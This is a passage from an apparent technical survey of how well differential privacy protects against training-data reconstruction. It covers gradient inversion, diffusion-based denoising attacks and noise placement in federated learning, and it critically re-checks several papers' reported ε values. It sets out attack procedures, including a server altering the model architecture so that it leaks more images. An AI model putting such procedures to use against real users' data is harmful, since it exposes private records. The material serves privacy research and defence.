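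Earlier work on average error used Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of outputs changes when a record changes slightly. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) proposed it as a measure of leakage about particular records, and *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) extended it to DP-SGD. The Cramér–Rao bound gives a lower limit on an attacker's average error, and this limit falls as Fisher information rises. But the usable form of the bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions would be right on average for every possible record.

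Real attackers have no reason to be unbiased. Suppose a pixel has a value between 0 and 1, and the release adds noise with standard deviation 2. An unbiased attacker who reports the noisy value has a mean squared error of 4. An attacker who ignores the release and always guesses 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. Bourne and Allison point out this problem in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, whose Fisher bounds put the error above 1 for every training image, while guessing the midpoint of each pixel's range gives at most 0.25.

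Guo and colleagues also derived a bound from Rényi differential privacy, but its usable form again assumes an unbiased attacker. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(e^(2ρ) − 1), regardless of how many dimensions the record has. At ρ = 10, that factor is about one 500-millionth. At the same ρ, the rate-distortion bound still leaves 99.8 percent of the squared error for an image with 12,288 independent normal coordinates.

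*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extended the Fisher approach to biased attackers with the van Trees inequality, which adds a term for prior knowledge. If the pixel's prior is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.3, the minimum squared error drops from 4 to 1/(1/4 + 1/0.09), or 0.088. This is just below the 0.09 the attacker would get by guessing the prior mean.

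The van Trees inequality needs a smooth prior, which Maeng and colleagues have to estimate for real data. They warn that the estimate can understate what an attacker knows and make the bound wrong. According to Bourne and Allison, one of their own attacks did beat the bound. Errors in Bourne and Allison's entropy estimate, by contrast, tend to weaken the guarantee without making it false. *Power Mechanism*, a 2025 paper on releasing tabular data, still uses the van Trees inequality because its bound must also cover biased attackers.

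Fisher information has one advantage over the rate-distortion bounds: it gives a separate figure for each record. Guo and colleagues found that these figures correlated strongly with how easily an attack could reconstruct each record.

### Averages and small secrets

The rate-distortion bounds set a minimum for the average error over all the records that the prior could produce, so an attacker may do much better on some of them. In Bourne and Allison's tests with at most 0.72 bits of leakage, between 9 and 40 percent of individual targets had errors below the bound. Many of these were probably close to the average image, which an attacker could have guessed without the release. But the bound also allows a few unusual people to be badly exposed, as long as the average error stays high.

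The evidence that an attacker can recover a record above the threshold is narrower. The entropy bound covers any ρ-zCDP mechanism, including DP-SGD, but the matching attack applies to linear regression with noise added once at the end. A deep network might need a larger ρ before an attacker could recover a record from it. In the matching attack, the attacker also knows every other record. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues expect that if several records were unknown, a linear model's optimum would generally not determine the individual records.

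The most serious limitation for someone choosing σ is that the harmful part of a record may be small. Identifying a random four-digit licence plate takes 9.2 nats, and one release can reveal that much once σ falls to about 0.23. By the shortlist formula, an attacker who knows the rest of the photograph could then identify the plate up to 72 percent of the time. If the photograph has 12,288 independent normal coordinates, at least 99.85 percent of the squared error over the whole picture remains after 9.2 nats are revealed.

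If the developer knows which part is sensitive, Bourne and Allison's method can address this by measuring error over that region or attribute alone. The relevant dimension is then that of the plate, and protecting it takes about 36 times as much noise as the ρ = d threshold for the whole photograph implies.

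## What do clipping and noise do to gradient inversion attacks?

Limits on the information available to an attacker apply to every attack, including ones nobody has invented. Published attacks use specific procedures to recover the record, and these often fail even when the noise is too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Inversion by optimisation

Patient A's record took only a division to recover because the model had a single neuron. Against a deep network, an attacker who knows the parameters and has seen the gradient usually searches for the image. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, set out the usual procedure:

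1. Start with an image of random noise and a guess at its label.
2. Compute the gradient that this image would produce in the model.
3. Measure the mismatch between that gradient and the observed one, for example by their squared distance.
4. Work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the mismatch, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mismatch stops falling.

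Unlike training, the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. In one test, 200 rounds turned random noise into a recognisable handwritten digit. But the search often stalled or diverged even without privacy protection, and the experimenters had to start from network weights they knew would work.

Many different images can produce nearly the same gradient, so attackers add penalties, called regularisers, that favour plausible images. A common one is total variation, which penalises speckle by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) adds a penalty based on the gradient itself. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs, so an attacker can use these gradients to find a small subspace that contains the inputs and penalise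 guesses outside it. For batches of 16 small photographs, one version of this penalty cut the perceptual error (LPIPS) from 0.21 to 0.08.

Larger batches make the search harder because the attacker has to find all the images at once from a single gradient. Without the subspace penalty, the error in the same experiments rose to 0.60 for batches of 256. But *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows that batch size is still weak protection for networks whose first layer is fully connected and whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the division that exposed patient A's record gives that image exactly. The attacker then subtracts this image's contribution from the other neurons, which leaves some of them with only one image, and repeats the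 process. A server that only observed training, without tampering with it, recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Noise should be a bigger obstacle to this attack than batch size, since an error in one recovered image would carry over into the next subtraction.

The server often designs the model too, and can choose an architecture that leaks more. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, adapted with LoRA, a method that trains only small add-on matrices. These gradients contain little information about where each patch belongs, so reconstructions tend to be jumbled. In their attack, the server adds trainable position parameters to every block of the network. For single CIFAR-10 images, this raised the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstruction and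 the original from 0.34 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. With batches of four, SSIM fell to 0.63. The altered model classified images as accurately as the original, so its users would have little reason to object.

### What clipping removes

Clipping shortens a gradient but doesn't change its direction, so the server could still recover patient A's inputs from the clipped gradient. However, clipping can hide the length of A's stay. A's gradient is the prediction error times (2, 5, 1, 1), a vector of length 5.6, so with C = 5, every positive error of at least one night gives the same clipped gradient. The server can no longer tell whether A stayed zero, one, two or three nights.

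Clipping also changes the proportions in which the records in a batch mix. Without clipping, the division gave an average of three parts patient A to one part patient B. Clipping both gradients to length 5 changes the ratio to about 1.8 to one. This mixture is no harder to invert for an attacker who knows the clipping length C and clips the gradients of the guesses in the same way.

Many attacks ignore the gradient's length. Bouros and Liavas, following Geiping and colleagues, measure the mismatch between two gradients by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. When Badiya and colleagues clipped the gradient of a single image and added no noise, their attack's SSIM fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

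### What noise does to the search

Suppose the attacker has subtracted everything but the target's clipped gradient g and the noise n, and measures the mismatch by squared distance. For the true image the mismatch is ‖n‖². For a wrong image whose gradient lies at distance D from g, it is

D² − 2Dt + ‖n‖²,

where t is the noise's component along the line from g to the wrong image's gradient. The large term ‖n‖² appears in both and cancels, however many parameters the model has. The wrong image therefore fits better than the true one whenever t exceeds D/2. Since t has standard deviation σC, this happens with probability Φ(−D/(2σC)).

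At σ = 0.1, an unrelated image whose gradient has length C and is at right angles to g matches the noisy gradient better than the true image does in fewer than one in a trillion releases. An image that differs only in some detail, with D = 0.1C, matches it better 31 percent of the time, so noise hides fine detail first. At σ = 1, even the unrelated image matches it better 24 percent of the time.

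A gradient inversion attack searches all the images it can reach for the one whose gradient best matches the noisy gradient, so it fits the noise as well as the signal. The result is often speckle whose gradient reproduces accidental patterns in the noise. Regularisers help by ruling out such images, but they may also smooth away real detail.

### The 2023 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hayes and colleagues tested in 2023 how much noise this kind of search can tolerate when the attacker has nearly every other advantage. Their informed adversary saw the noisy gradient from each of 100 full-batch steps and knew the target's label. After subtracting the known gradients, the attacker started from random pixels and ran a million rounds of optimisation, with up to five restarts. The attack clipped each guess's gradient as training had, and scored the guess by combining two measures of mismatch,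 summed over all 100 steps.

The researchers ran the attack on 1,000 targets from each dataset. They considered reconstructions near-perfect when the average pixel error was smaller than the distance from a typical image to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The attack began to work well only at ε between 10² and 10³ on MNIST, and between 10³ and 10⁴ on CIFAR-10. At large ε, an older attack that saw only the finished model did worse by orders of magnitude, even though the attacker trained 40,000 models to prepare it.

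The noise multipliers behind these figures follow from μ = √T/σ and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| ε | σ in each of the 100 steps | σ of one equivalent release | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.95 | 0.095 | 56 |
| 10³ | 0.25 | 0.025 | 830 |
| 10⁴ | 0.073 | 0.0073 | 9,400 |

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and each count falls inside the range of ρ where the attack began to work on that dataset. This fits the transition near ρ = d that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues later found for linear regression. The match is loose, because each range spans more than a factor of ten and the effective dimension of a handwritten digit is well below 784.

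The thresholds are specific to this attack and are not safe levels of ε. The attacker knew nothing about the images beyond their size and the range of pixel values. The shortlist attack, which starts from a few candidates, succeeded far more often at the same noise level.

### An attacker with no idea what the data look like

*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) gives exact formulas for how well an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data can reconstruct a record. The attacker replaces the model with a single weighted sum of the inputs and uses that sum as the loss. The gradient is then the record itself, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it. Under DP-SGD, the attacker receives the record, scaled down to length C if it is longer, plus noise of standard deviation σC in each of its N entries, and submits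 this as the reconstruction.

If clipping leaves the record unchanged, the squared error averaged over its N entries has expected value C²σ². The probability that this average falls below a tolerance η is the probability that a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom falls below Nη/(C²σ²). For long records, this probability is close to 0 or 1 unless η is near C²σ². With N = 1,000, the error is at least 10 percent below C²σ² in about 1 percent of releases, and at least 20 percent below it in fewer than one in a million.

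A scaled-down picture is merely darker, so Ziller and colleagues also calculate the correlation between the record and the reconstruction, which ignores overall brightness. Its expected value is at most 1/√(1 + Nσ²) for one release, and after T releases of the same record the attacker can average them, which replaces σ² by σ²/T. They set this beside the cap for an attacker with a shortlist of ten:

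| σ | Releases | Cap with a shortlist of ten | Highest expected correlation, no prior, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38.9% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 97.0% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 0.95 |

After ten releases at σ = 1, one attacker almost always identifies the record and the other has little more than static.

These success rates describe one crude attack, and slightly better-informed attackers can do better. At C = σ = 1, the formula gives an average squared error of 1 for pixels between 0 and 1, at least four times the error of guessing mid-grey for every pixel. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a good model of images could do substantially better, and recommend that developers report these figures only alongside the worst-case ones.

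### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues ran their attack on a small network that classifies digits. Without protection, the reconstructed digit was easy to recognise. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the attack produced only noise. That ε covers a whole training run, but the attack used a single gradient. The privacy of that gradient depends on the noise multiplier, and they say only that they used the default.

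They also tested a variant called PDP-SGD, which adds a penalty term to the loss instead of clipping gradients and adding random noise. The attack worked as well as it did with no protection, which they present as a gap between formal privacy and practice. A simpler explanation is that the variant, as they describe it, gives no formal privacy guarantee, because the penalty changes the gradient deterministically and only randomness protects against an informed adversary.

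Bouros and Liavas give enough detail to work out a guarantee. They clipped each image's gradient to C = 1 with standard DP-SGD software, added noise, and attacked batches of 32 images. The models themselves came from ordinary training without noise. The multipliers convert to these values of ε for a single release at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Network | σ | ε, approximately | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.0082 | 8,000 | All attacks badly degraded |
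| Three-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.0046 | 25,000 | Some images recognisable |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.0046 | 25,000 | Too noisy for meaningful reconstruction |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.0026 | 78,000 | Some images recognisable |

At ε of about 25,000, attacks recover recognisable pictures from one network but not the other, even though both have the same formal guarantee. VGG-16 is much larger than the three-layer network, so noise is added to far more parameters. At σ = 0.0026, the noise in VGG-16's gradient has about 32 times the energy of the signal, whereas in the three-layer network at σ = 0.0046, noise and signal have equal energy.

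*SPEAR++* (2025) reports that its attack is effective "under DP-SGD noise". In one test, with C = 2, a noise level of 0.0001 and a batch of 20, the reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2.5 percent of the brightness range. The noise multiplier σ is at most 0.002 and ε is above 100,000, whether the reported noise level is a standard deviation or a multiplier, and whether the noise is added to the sum or the average of the 20 gradients. The test shows that the attack tolerates slight noise, but it doesn't show that the attack defeats DP-SGD at the settings developers use.

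### Converting reported noise into a multiplier

Many tests of gradient inversion attacks add noise with a fixed standard deviation but don't limit the length of the gradients. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate hides a gradient of length 0.05 well but barely hides one of length 100. Unless the length is limited, the noise doesn't guarantee any finite ε, no matter how badly the attack performs.

If the experimenters did clip each record's gradient first, the conversion takes three steps:

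1. Find the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), which tests a diffusion-based attack, gives a variance of 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.1.
2. If the noise was added to an average over the batch, multiply by the batch size to get the noise in the sum.
3. Divide by C to get σ.

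For one release at δ = 10⁻⁵ and σ below about 0.1, ε is close to 1/(2σ²) + 4.2/σ. Repeated steps and random sampling change the total ε, as they do in any DP-SGD run.

Badiya and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to the gradient, and in one version of the test clipped the noisy result to length 4. Clipping at that point is post-processing. It shrinks the signal and the noise together, so it cannot supply the missing bound on the gradient. These are the SSIM scores for single CIFAR-10 images:

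| Defence | Earlier attack | With added position parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Clipping to 4 only | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Noise, then clipping to 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

None of these defences has a finite ε. If the experimenters had clipped gradients to a norm of 4 before adding noise, noise of 0.1 would give a noise multiplier of σ = 0.025 and an ε near 970 for one release. Noise of 0.01 would give σ = 0.0025 and an ε of about 82,000. Both values of ε are worthless as guarantees by the usual standards, yet noise of 0.01 cuts the better attack's SSIM from 0.79 to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 reduces it to almost nothing.

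ε measures how well an attacker can check a guess, not how well they can find an unknown image, so a large ε does not show that inversion works. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training with ε well above 1,000 protected against membership attacks better than some defences that offer no formal guarantee.

A failed attack also doesn't establish a guarantee. If the gradients were clipped first, noise of 0.01 would correspond to a ρ of 80,000, while a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers. The information limit would then easily allow a near-perfect copy, so the low SSIM may reflect a weak attack. In the first row of the table, the earlier attack's score of 0.34 might have suggested that LoRA itself protects images, but a small change to the architecture more than doubled the score.

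For language models, *SOMP* (2026) reports that its text reconstructions get worse rapidly as Gaussian noise increases, and notes that these tests carry no formal guarantee. *TIGER* (2026) reports that its attack, which combines information from several layers of a transformer, remains effective under added noise. *ARES* uses Laplace noise in its tests, so the Gaussian conversion does not apply to its values of ε.

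In at least one setting, reconstruction worked at a much smaller ε than in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiment. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack on models trained with DP-SGD on as few as ten images. Its CIFAR-10 reconstructions became very blurry only when ε fell to between 10 and 20. That test used a very large δ of 10^(−1.1), or about 0.08. For a single Gaussian release, the same noise would have an ε of roughly 20 to 35 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That is still well below the threshold of several hundred or more that the 2023 search would suggest, so a developer who relied on that threshold would not have protected these ten images.

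## Can an attacker remove the noise with a model of what the data look like?

The inversion attacks described so far used little knowledge of images beyond the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so they often returned speckle. An attacker with a good model of photographs can recognise the speckle as noise and replace it with more likely image content. This can improve the picture a great deal, but it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

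### Denoising as estimation

Suppose an attacker wants the brightness of one pixel, measured as its difference x from that pixel's average over many photographs. Across photographs, x follows N(0, w²). The attacker sees y, which is x plus noise of standard deviation s. Balle and Wang give the estimate with the smallest average squared error:

x̂ = w²/(w² + s²) · y.

The attacker shrinks the noisy value towards the average, and shrinks it more when there is more noise. This reduces the expected squared error from s² to w²s²/(w² + s²). For a whole signal distributed as N(0, w²I), the attacker does this to each coordinate separately.

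If w = 0.25 and s = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the shrinkage factor is 0.2, so a reading of y = 0.6 becomes 0.12.

| Guess | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The noisy value y | 0.25 |
| The average, ignoring the release | 0.0625 |
| The shrunken value 0.2y | 0.05 |

Denoising removes 80 percent of the noisy picture's error, but most of that improvement comes from what the attacker knew beforehand. An attacker who never saw the release could reach an error of 0.0625 by guessing the average, and using the release lowers that error by only 20 percent.

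Shrinking y is post-processing, so it does not change ε. The picture can still improve, because the guarantee limits what the output adds to prior knowledge, not how good the final guess is. A better model of faces can raise the baseline κ, and with it the cap on reconstruction, but it does not change μ. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this comparison in its privacy goal, which is that an adversary who has the trained model should not reconstruct the data better than one who has only the prior.

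Honest users can denoise too, and Balle and Wang recommend denoising to make published statistics more accurate, since the publisher knows the distribution of the noise.

### Starting a diffusion model from a noisy image

A diffusion model learns a far better description of photographs than an average and a spread for each pixel. Its developers add Gaussian noise to clean images at many levels and train a network to predict the noise. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little at a time until a plausible picture remains.

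An attacker can start this process partway through, from a noisy image of the target. Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, first released as a preprint in 2024, do so as follows:

1. The server uses Ziller and colleagues' attack to obtain the image, scaled down to length C, plus noise of standard deviation σC in each entry.
2. The attacker scales the image back up to its original length ‖x‖. This scales the noise up as well, to σ‖x‖. The attacker doesn't know ‖x‖ but can try several values and keep the best-looking result.
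3. The attacker finds the step in the diffusion model's schedule at which the noise is just above this level.
4. The model runs the remaining steps down to a clean image. The attack uses a version without fresh randomness at each step, which stays closer to the original.

For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph in the paper has length 27.2. At σ = 1/30, the noise after rescaling has a standard deviation of about 0.9 per pixel, which is nearly as large as the whole range from black to white.

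Schwethelm and colleagues attacked 5,000 test images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the celebrity faces of CelebA-HQ, and ImageNet, with the last two at 256 by 256 pixels. The diffusion models had not trained on these images. The results depend on μ = C/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, so μ is 1/σ for one release. (The paper writes μ as C/σ and calls σ the noise multiplier, which gives the same number when C = 1, as in its worked example.)

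Around μ = 20, the reconstructions began to depart from the original but still shared broad attributes with it, such as colours, the kind of object or a person's gender. At μ = 5 and below, the model still produced clean, plausible pictures, but on average they were no more similar to the original than one test image is to another.

For one release at δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 20 corresponds to σ = 0.05 and an ε of about 280, and μ = 5 to σ = 0.2 and an ε of about 33. Ordinary settings use a larger σ, so the noise may be strong enough for a single release, but μ grows over a run. If the server extracts the same image at every full-batch step and averages the results, a run with σ = 1 reaches μ = 5 after 25 steps and μ = 20 after 400.

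The learned prior makes a large difference. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so the threshold ρ = d, near which the linear-regression attack begins to work, lies at a μ of about 630. The diffusion attack still preserves broad attributes with about 30 times as much noise as at that threshold, which is consistent with photographs having a much lower effective dimension than their pixel count. A release reveals at most 290 bits at μ = 20 and 18 bits at μ = 5. Conventional denoisers, which use only general regularities of images, did much worse than the diffusion model at every noise level. Having to estimate the noise level from the image weakened the attack only slightly.

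At μ = 5, the trade-off function still allows an attacker with a shortlist of 256 equally likely images to pick the right one up to 99 percent of the time. Schwethelm and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking the result at this μ as a sign of good privacy protection. They could still infer the person's gender for one of the CelebA-HQ faces. An average similarity score can reach its floor even when the output still reveals an attribute of the person.

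The attack also assumed a server that can isolate one image and devote the whole gradient to it. In a more ordinary test, the researchers inserted an extra layer into a standard network and attacked batches of 64. The rest of the network's gradient then counts towards the clipping norm too, leaving less of the permitted length for the entries that carry the image. At μ = 1,000 (an ε of about 500,000 for one release), the diffusion model recovered recognisable features from many images that otherwise looked like noise.

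### When the prior does not match the target

An attacker may not have a model trained on the right kind of image. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this by using a CIFAR-10 model to reconstruct images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, and an ImageNet model to reconstruct celebrity faces and chest X-rays. The further the target was from the model's training data, the higher μ had to be before the reconstructions resembled the target more than an unrelated test image did.

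With little noise, even a badly matched model gave reasonable results, because the noisy image determined most of the output. As the noise increased, the model relied more on what it had learned, and its output came to resemble its training data more than the target. Sensitive datasets such as rare medical scans may therefore have some extra protection, but only until someone trains a suitable model, and the developer cannot control when that happens.

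### Using a learned prior on the gradient itself

In most networks, the gradient isn't a noisy copy of the image. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng et al., AAAI 2026) addresses this with an attack that starts a diffusion model from pure noise. At each step, the attack predicts the finished image, computes the gradient that image would produce in the attacked network, and adjusts the picture to bring this gradient closer to the leaked one. The diffusion model keeps the picture plausible throughout these adjustments.

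They added Gaussian noise with a variance between 0.0001 and 0.1 to the gradient of one image. They do not mention clipping, so no noise multiplier or finite ε follows. Had they first clipped the gradient to C = 1, a variance of 0.01 would mean σ = 0.1 and an ε of about 92. These are the peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (higher is better) for celebrity faces and a small convolutional network:

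| Attack | No noise | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 41.1 | 15.0 |
| Earlier attack with a fine-tuned diffusion model | 29.4 | 11.7 |
| GIFD, which uses an image generator | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| GGL, which uses an image generator | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| DLG, a plain search over pixels | 13.2 | 6.6 |

Noise shrinks the new attack's lead over the next-best attack from almost 12 decibels to about one. At 15 decibels, the typical pixel is off by nearly a fifth of the brightness range. At a noise variance of 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.125, which is worse than the 0.083 a plain grey rectangle would get for an image whose brightness values are spread evenly from black to white.

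Even these scores overstate how well a real attacker would do. With noise, the reconstruction improved at first, then got worse as it began to fit the noise, and the paper reports the score at the peak. Finding the peak requires the original image, which the attacker doesn't have.

Meng and colleagues tested their attack against noise only on faces, which their diffusion model had also been trained on, so their results don't show that it copes with noise when the prior doesn't match the data. They say the attack needs no prior knowledge of the target distribution, but without noise, the same attack on the same network scored 41.1 decibels on faces and only 26.0 on LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 27.4 on ImageNet.

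*Mjolnir* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model on gradients. The model denoises the leaked gradient, and a conventional inversion attack then searches for the image. A cleaner gradient is by itself weak evidence that the attack can recover the record. At σ = 1, the noise in a gradient with a million entries has a squared length of about a million times C², while guessing zero for every entry gives a squared error of at most C². A denoiser can therefore remove almost all of the error by outputting zeros, which contain no information about the record.

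### Can *Venom* recover images at ε = 1?

*Venom* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) makes the strongest claim against differential privacy. The attack uses only the gradient of the network's last layer. It divides the weight gradients by the bias gradients, much as the server did with patient A, and averages the results over the classes with the strongest signals. This gives a noisy estimate of the features the network extracted from the image. A second network, which the attacker has trained on other images and their noisy gradients, turns this estimate into a picture in one pass. Reconstructing an ImageNet picture takes under a second, compared with more than nine hours for *Mjolnir*.

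Hu and colleagues clip the weight and bias gradients separately to C = 1 and set the noise with the classical formula at δ = 10⁻⁵. The standard deviation is 4.84 for a stated ε of 1 and 0.48 for a stated ε of 10. Together the two clipped gradients can have length up to √2, so the noise multipliers are 3.4 and 0.34, and the exact condition gives ε values of about 1.1 and 16.

An attack counts as a success if the structural similarity (SSIM) exceeds 0.5. The baseline κ is the highest success rate an attacker could reach by submitting the same picture every time, without seeing any gradient. To check the reported success rates, we can use the trade-off function to find the lowest κ that makes each one possible.

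| Dataset | Stated ε | DLG | *Mjolnir* | *Venom* | Lowest κ that allows *Venom*'s rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0% | 8% | 90% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0% | 30% | 72% | 61% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0% | 62% | 88% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0% | 2% | 45% | 0.1% |

At ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, one fixed picture would have to score above 0.5 against 61 percent of the test photographs, which is hardly believable given that they include frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. A better prior cannot explain the figure, because κ already stands for the best possible fixed guess. Memorisation cannot explain it either. Even if the second network had stored every test photograph, the noisy gradient would carry at most 0.06 bits about which one to return.

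The most likely explanation is that the actual noise was smaller than the stated ε implies. Elsewhere, the paper gives the sensitivity as 2C/m, where m is the smallest number of records that a client holds. That would be appropriate for an average over m records, but the attack targets the gradient of a single image. With m = 100, noise labelled ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the actual ε for the image would be about 170. It is unclear from the paper which formula the experiments used. Each score comes from only 50 images per dataset, but sampling error of a few points would not explain the gap. Until someone reproduces the result with a verified noise multiplier, it is poor evidence that an attacker can remove DP-SGD's noise at ε = 1.

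### Telling recovered content from invented content

A generative model always produces a picture, even when the gradient carries no useful information. A sharp picture is therefore not evidence that the gradient leaked private data, and the usual scores are of limited help in judging whether it did.

Pixel error favours blurry reconstructions. In the one-pixel example, the shrunken value had a squared error of 0.05. An attacker who wants a sharp image might instead draw at random from the values plausible given y. This doubles the expected error to 0.10, which is worse than the 0.0625 from ignoring the release. A sharp reconstruction that contains leaked information can therefore have a higher pixel error than a blurry average face that contains none.

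Perceptual scores such as LPIPS can mislead in the opposite direction, because they may improve when the model adds realistic skin and hair of its own. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) recommended LPIPS as close to human perception, and showed that attackers can recover the general content of an image even when SSIM and pixel-based scores don't reflect it. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared several measures, including LPIPS, with human judgements of privacy leakage and found that all of them correlated only weakly with those judgements.

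A better test compares the attack with a guess from the prior alone. The tester runs the same generator without the target's gradient, or with another person's gradient, and scores the result against the target the same way. Only the difference between the two scores counts as leakage. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues reports such a baseline. Schwethelm and colleagues come closer by comparing their scores with the average similarity between test images, although a well-chosen fixed guess could beat that average.

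The same comparison applies to identifying details. If 80 percent of the people in a dataset have brown eyes, a reconstruction that shows the right eye colour 80 percent of the time is no more accurate than guessing brown for everyone. A correctly reconstructed scar or name badge is stronger evidence of a leak, because a model would rarely produce the right one by chance.

Another test is whether a reconstruction identifies its target. On CIFAR-10, Schwethelm and colleagues matched each reconstruction to the most similar of 256 candidate images. The success rate came close to the theoretical bound with weaker noise, but at μ = 5 and below the attack recovered no unique features. Invented details don't help in this test. But the candidates need to resemble one another, or a match may show only that the attack recovered the main colour.

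An attacker doesn't have the original to compare a reconstruction with, but can generate several pictures from the same noisy image, with fresh randomness each time, and see what they have in common. Schwethelm and colleagues generated five pictures per noisy image and found that the pictures' similarity to one another was a good estimate of their similarity to the original. For one celebrity, hair colour stayed the same across the pictures down to μ = 20.

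The reconstructions can still agree because of the prior. If nearly every face in the training data is smiling, all five reconstructions will probably show a smile, whether or not the target was smiling. To find out which features came from the gradient, the attacker also has to check how often each feature appears in pictures that the model generates from pure noise.

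## Does the guarantee hold against the server in federated learning?

In each round of federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals send updates computed on their own data, and a central server combines them into an improved model. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that keeping the data on the clients does not by itself ensure privacy. An ε computed for the finished model also does not necessarily apply to the server, which often has access to far more information than the model's users do.

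### Three places to add the noise

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round, and each clips its update to length C. The noise can enter in three ways:

| Arrangement | Who adds noise | What the server sees | Against whom the stated ε holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, after summing | Every client's exact update | Other clients and users of the model, but not the server |
| Local | Each client, enough to protect itself | Every client's noisy update | Everyone, including the server |
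| Distributed | Each client, a small share | Only the noisy sum | Everyone, if enough clients add their shares |

Distributed noise relies on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of the updates without the individual messages. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) describes a version with several helper machines:

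1. Each client agrees on a secret with each helper, and both derive the same random-looking mask from it.
2. The client adds all its masks to its update and sends the result to the server.
3. Each helper adds up its masks for all the clients and sends the server only the total.
4. The server adds up the masked updates and subtracts the helpers' totals, which leaves the sum of the updates.

The server cannot unmask a single client's update unless every helper colludes with it. But the masks cancel exactly, so they add no noise to the sum and provide no ε guarantee. Someone who knew the other 99 updates could still subtract them from the sum to recover the remaining one. With the noise shares included, the sum is as private and as accurate as if a trusted server had added the noise. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) likewise rates the trade-off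 between privacy and accuracy as equal to that with a trusted server.

### One round, two noise multipliers

If each of the 100 clients adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1C, the variances add, so the noise in the sum has a variance of 100 × 0.01C² = C² and the noise multiplier is 1. This gives μ = 1 and ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single client's message seen alone has a noise multiplier of 0.1, which gives μ = 10 and an ε of about 92. For an attacker who could guess a secret once in 10,000 tries without the release, the upper bound on the chance of reconstructing it is 0.33 percent from the sum and almost 100 percent from the single message.

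Between these extremes, the protection depends on how many clients add noise that the attacker does not know. If h clients do, including the target, the noise multiplier is 0.1√h.

| Clients adding unknown noise | σ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Cap at κ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.33% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 18 | 29% |
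| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 92 | almost 100% |

The guarantee weakens slowly at first as the number of dishonest clients grows, so a few of them do little harm. A server that can choose which clients take part is a greater danger.

### A server that controls the other clients

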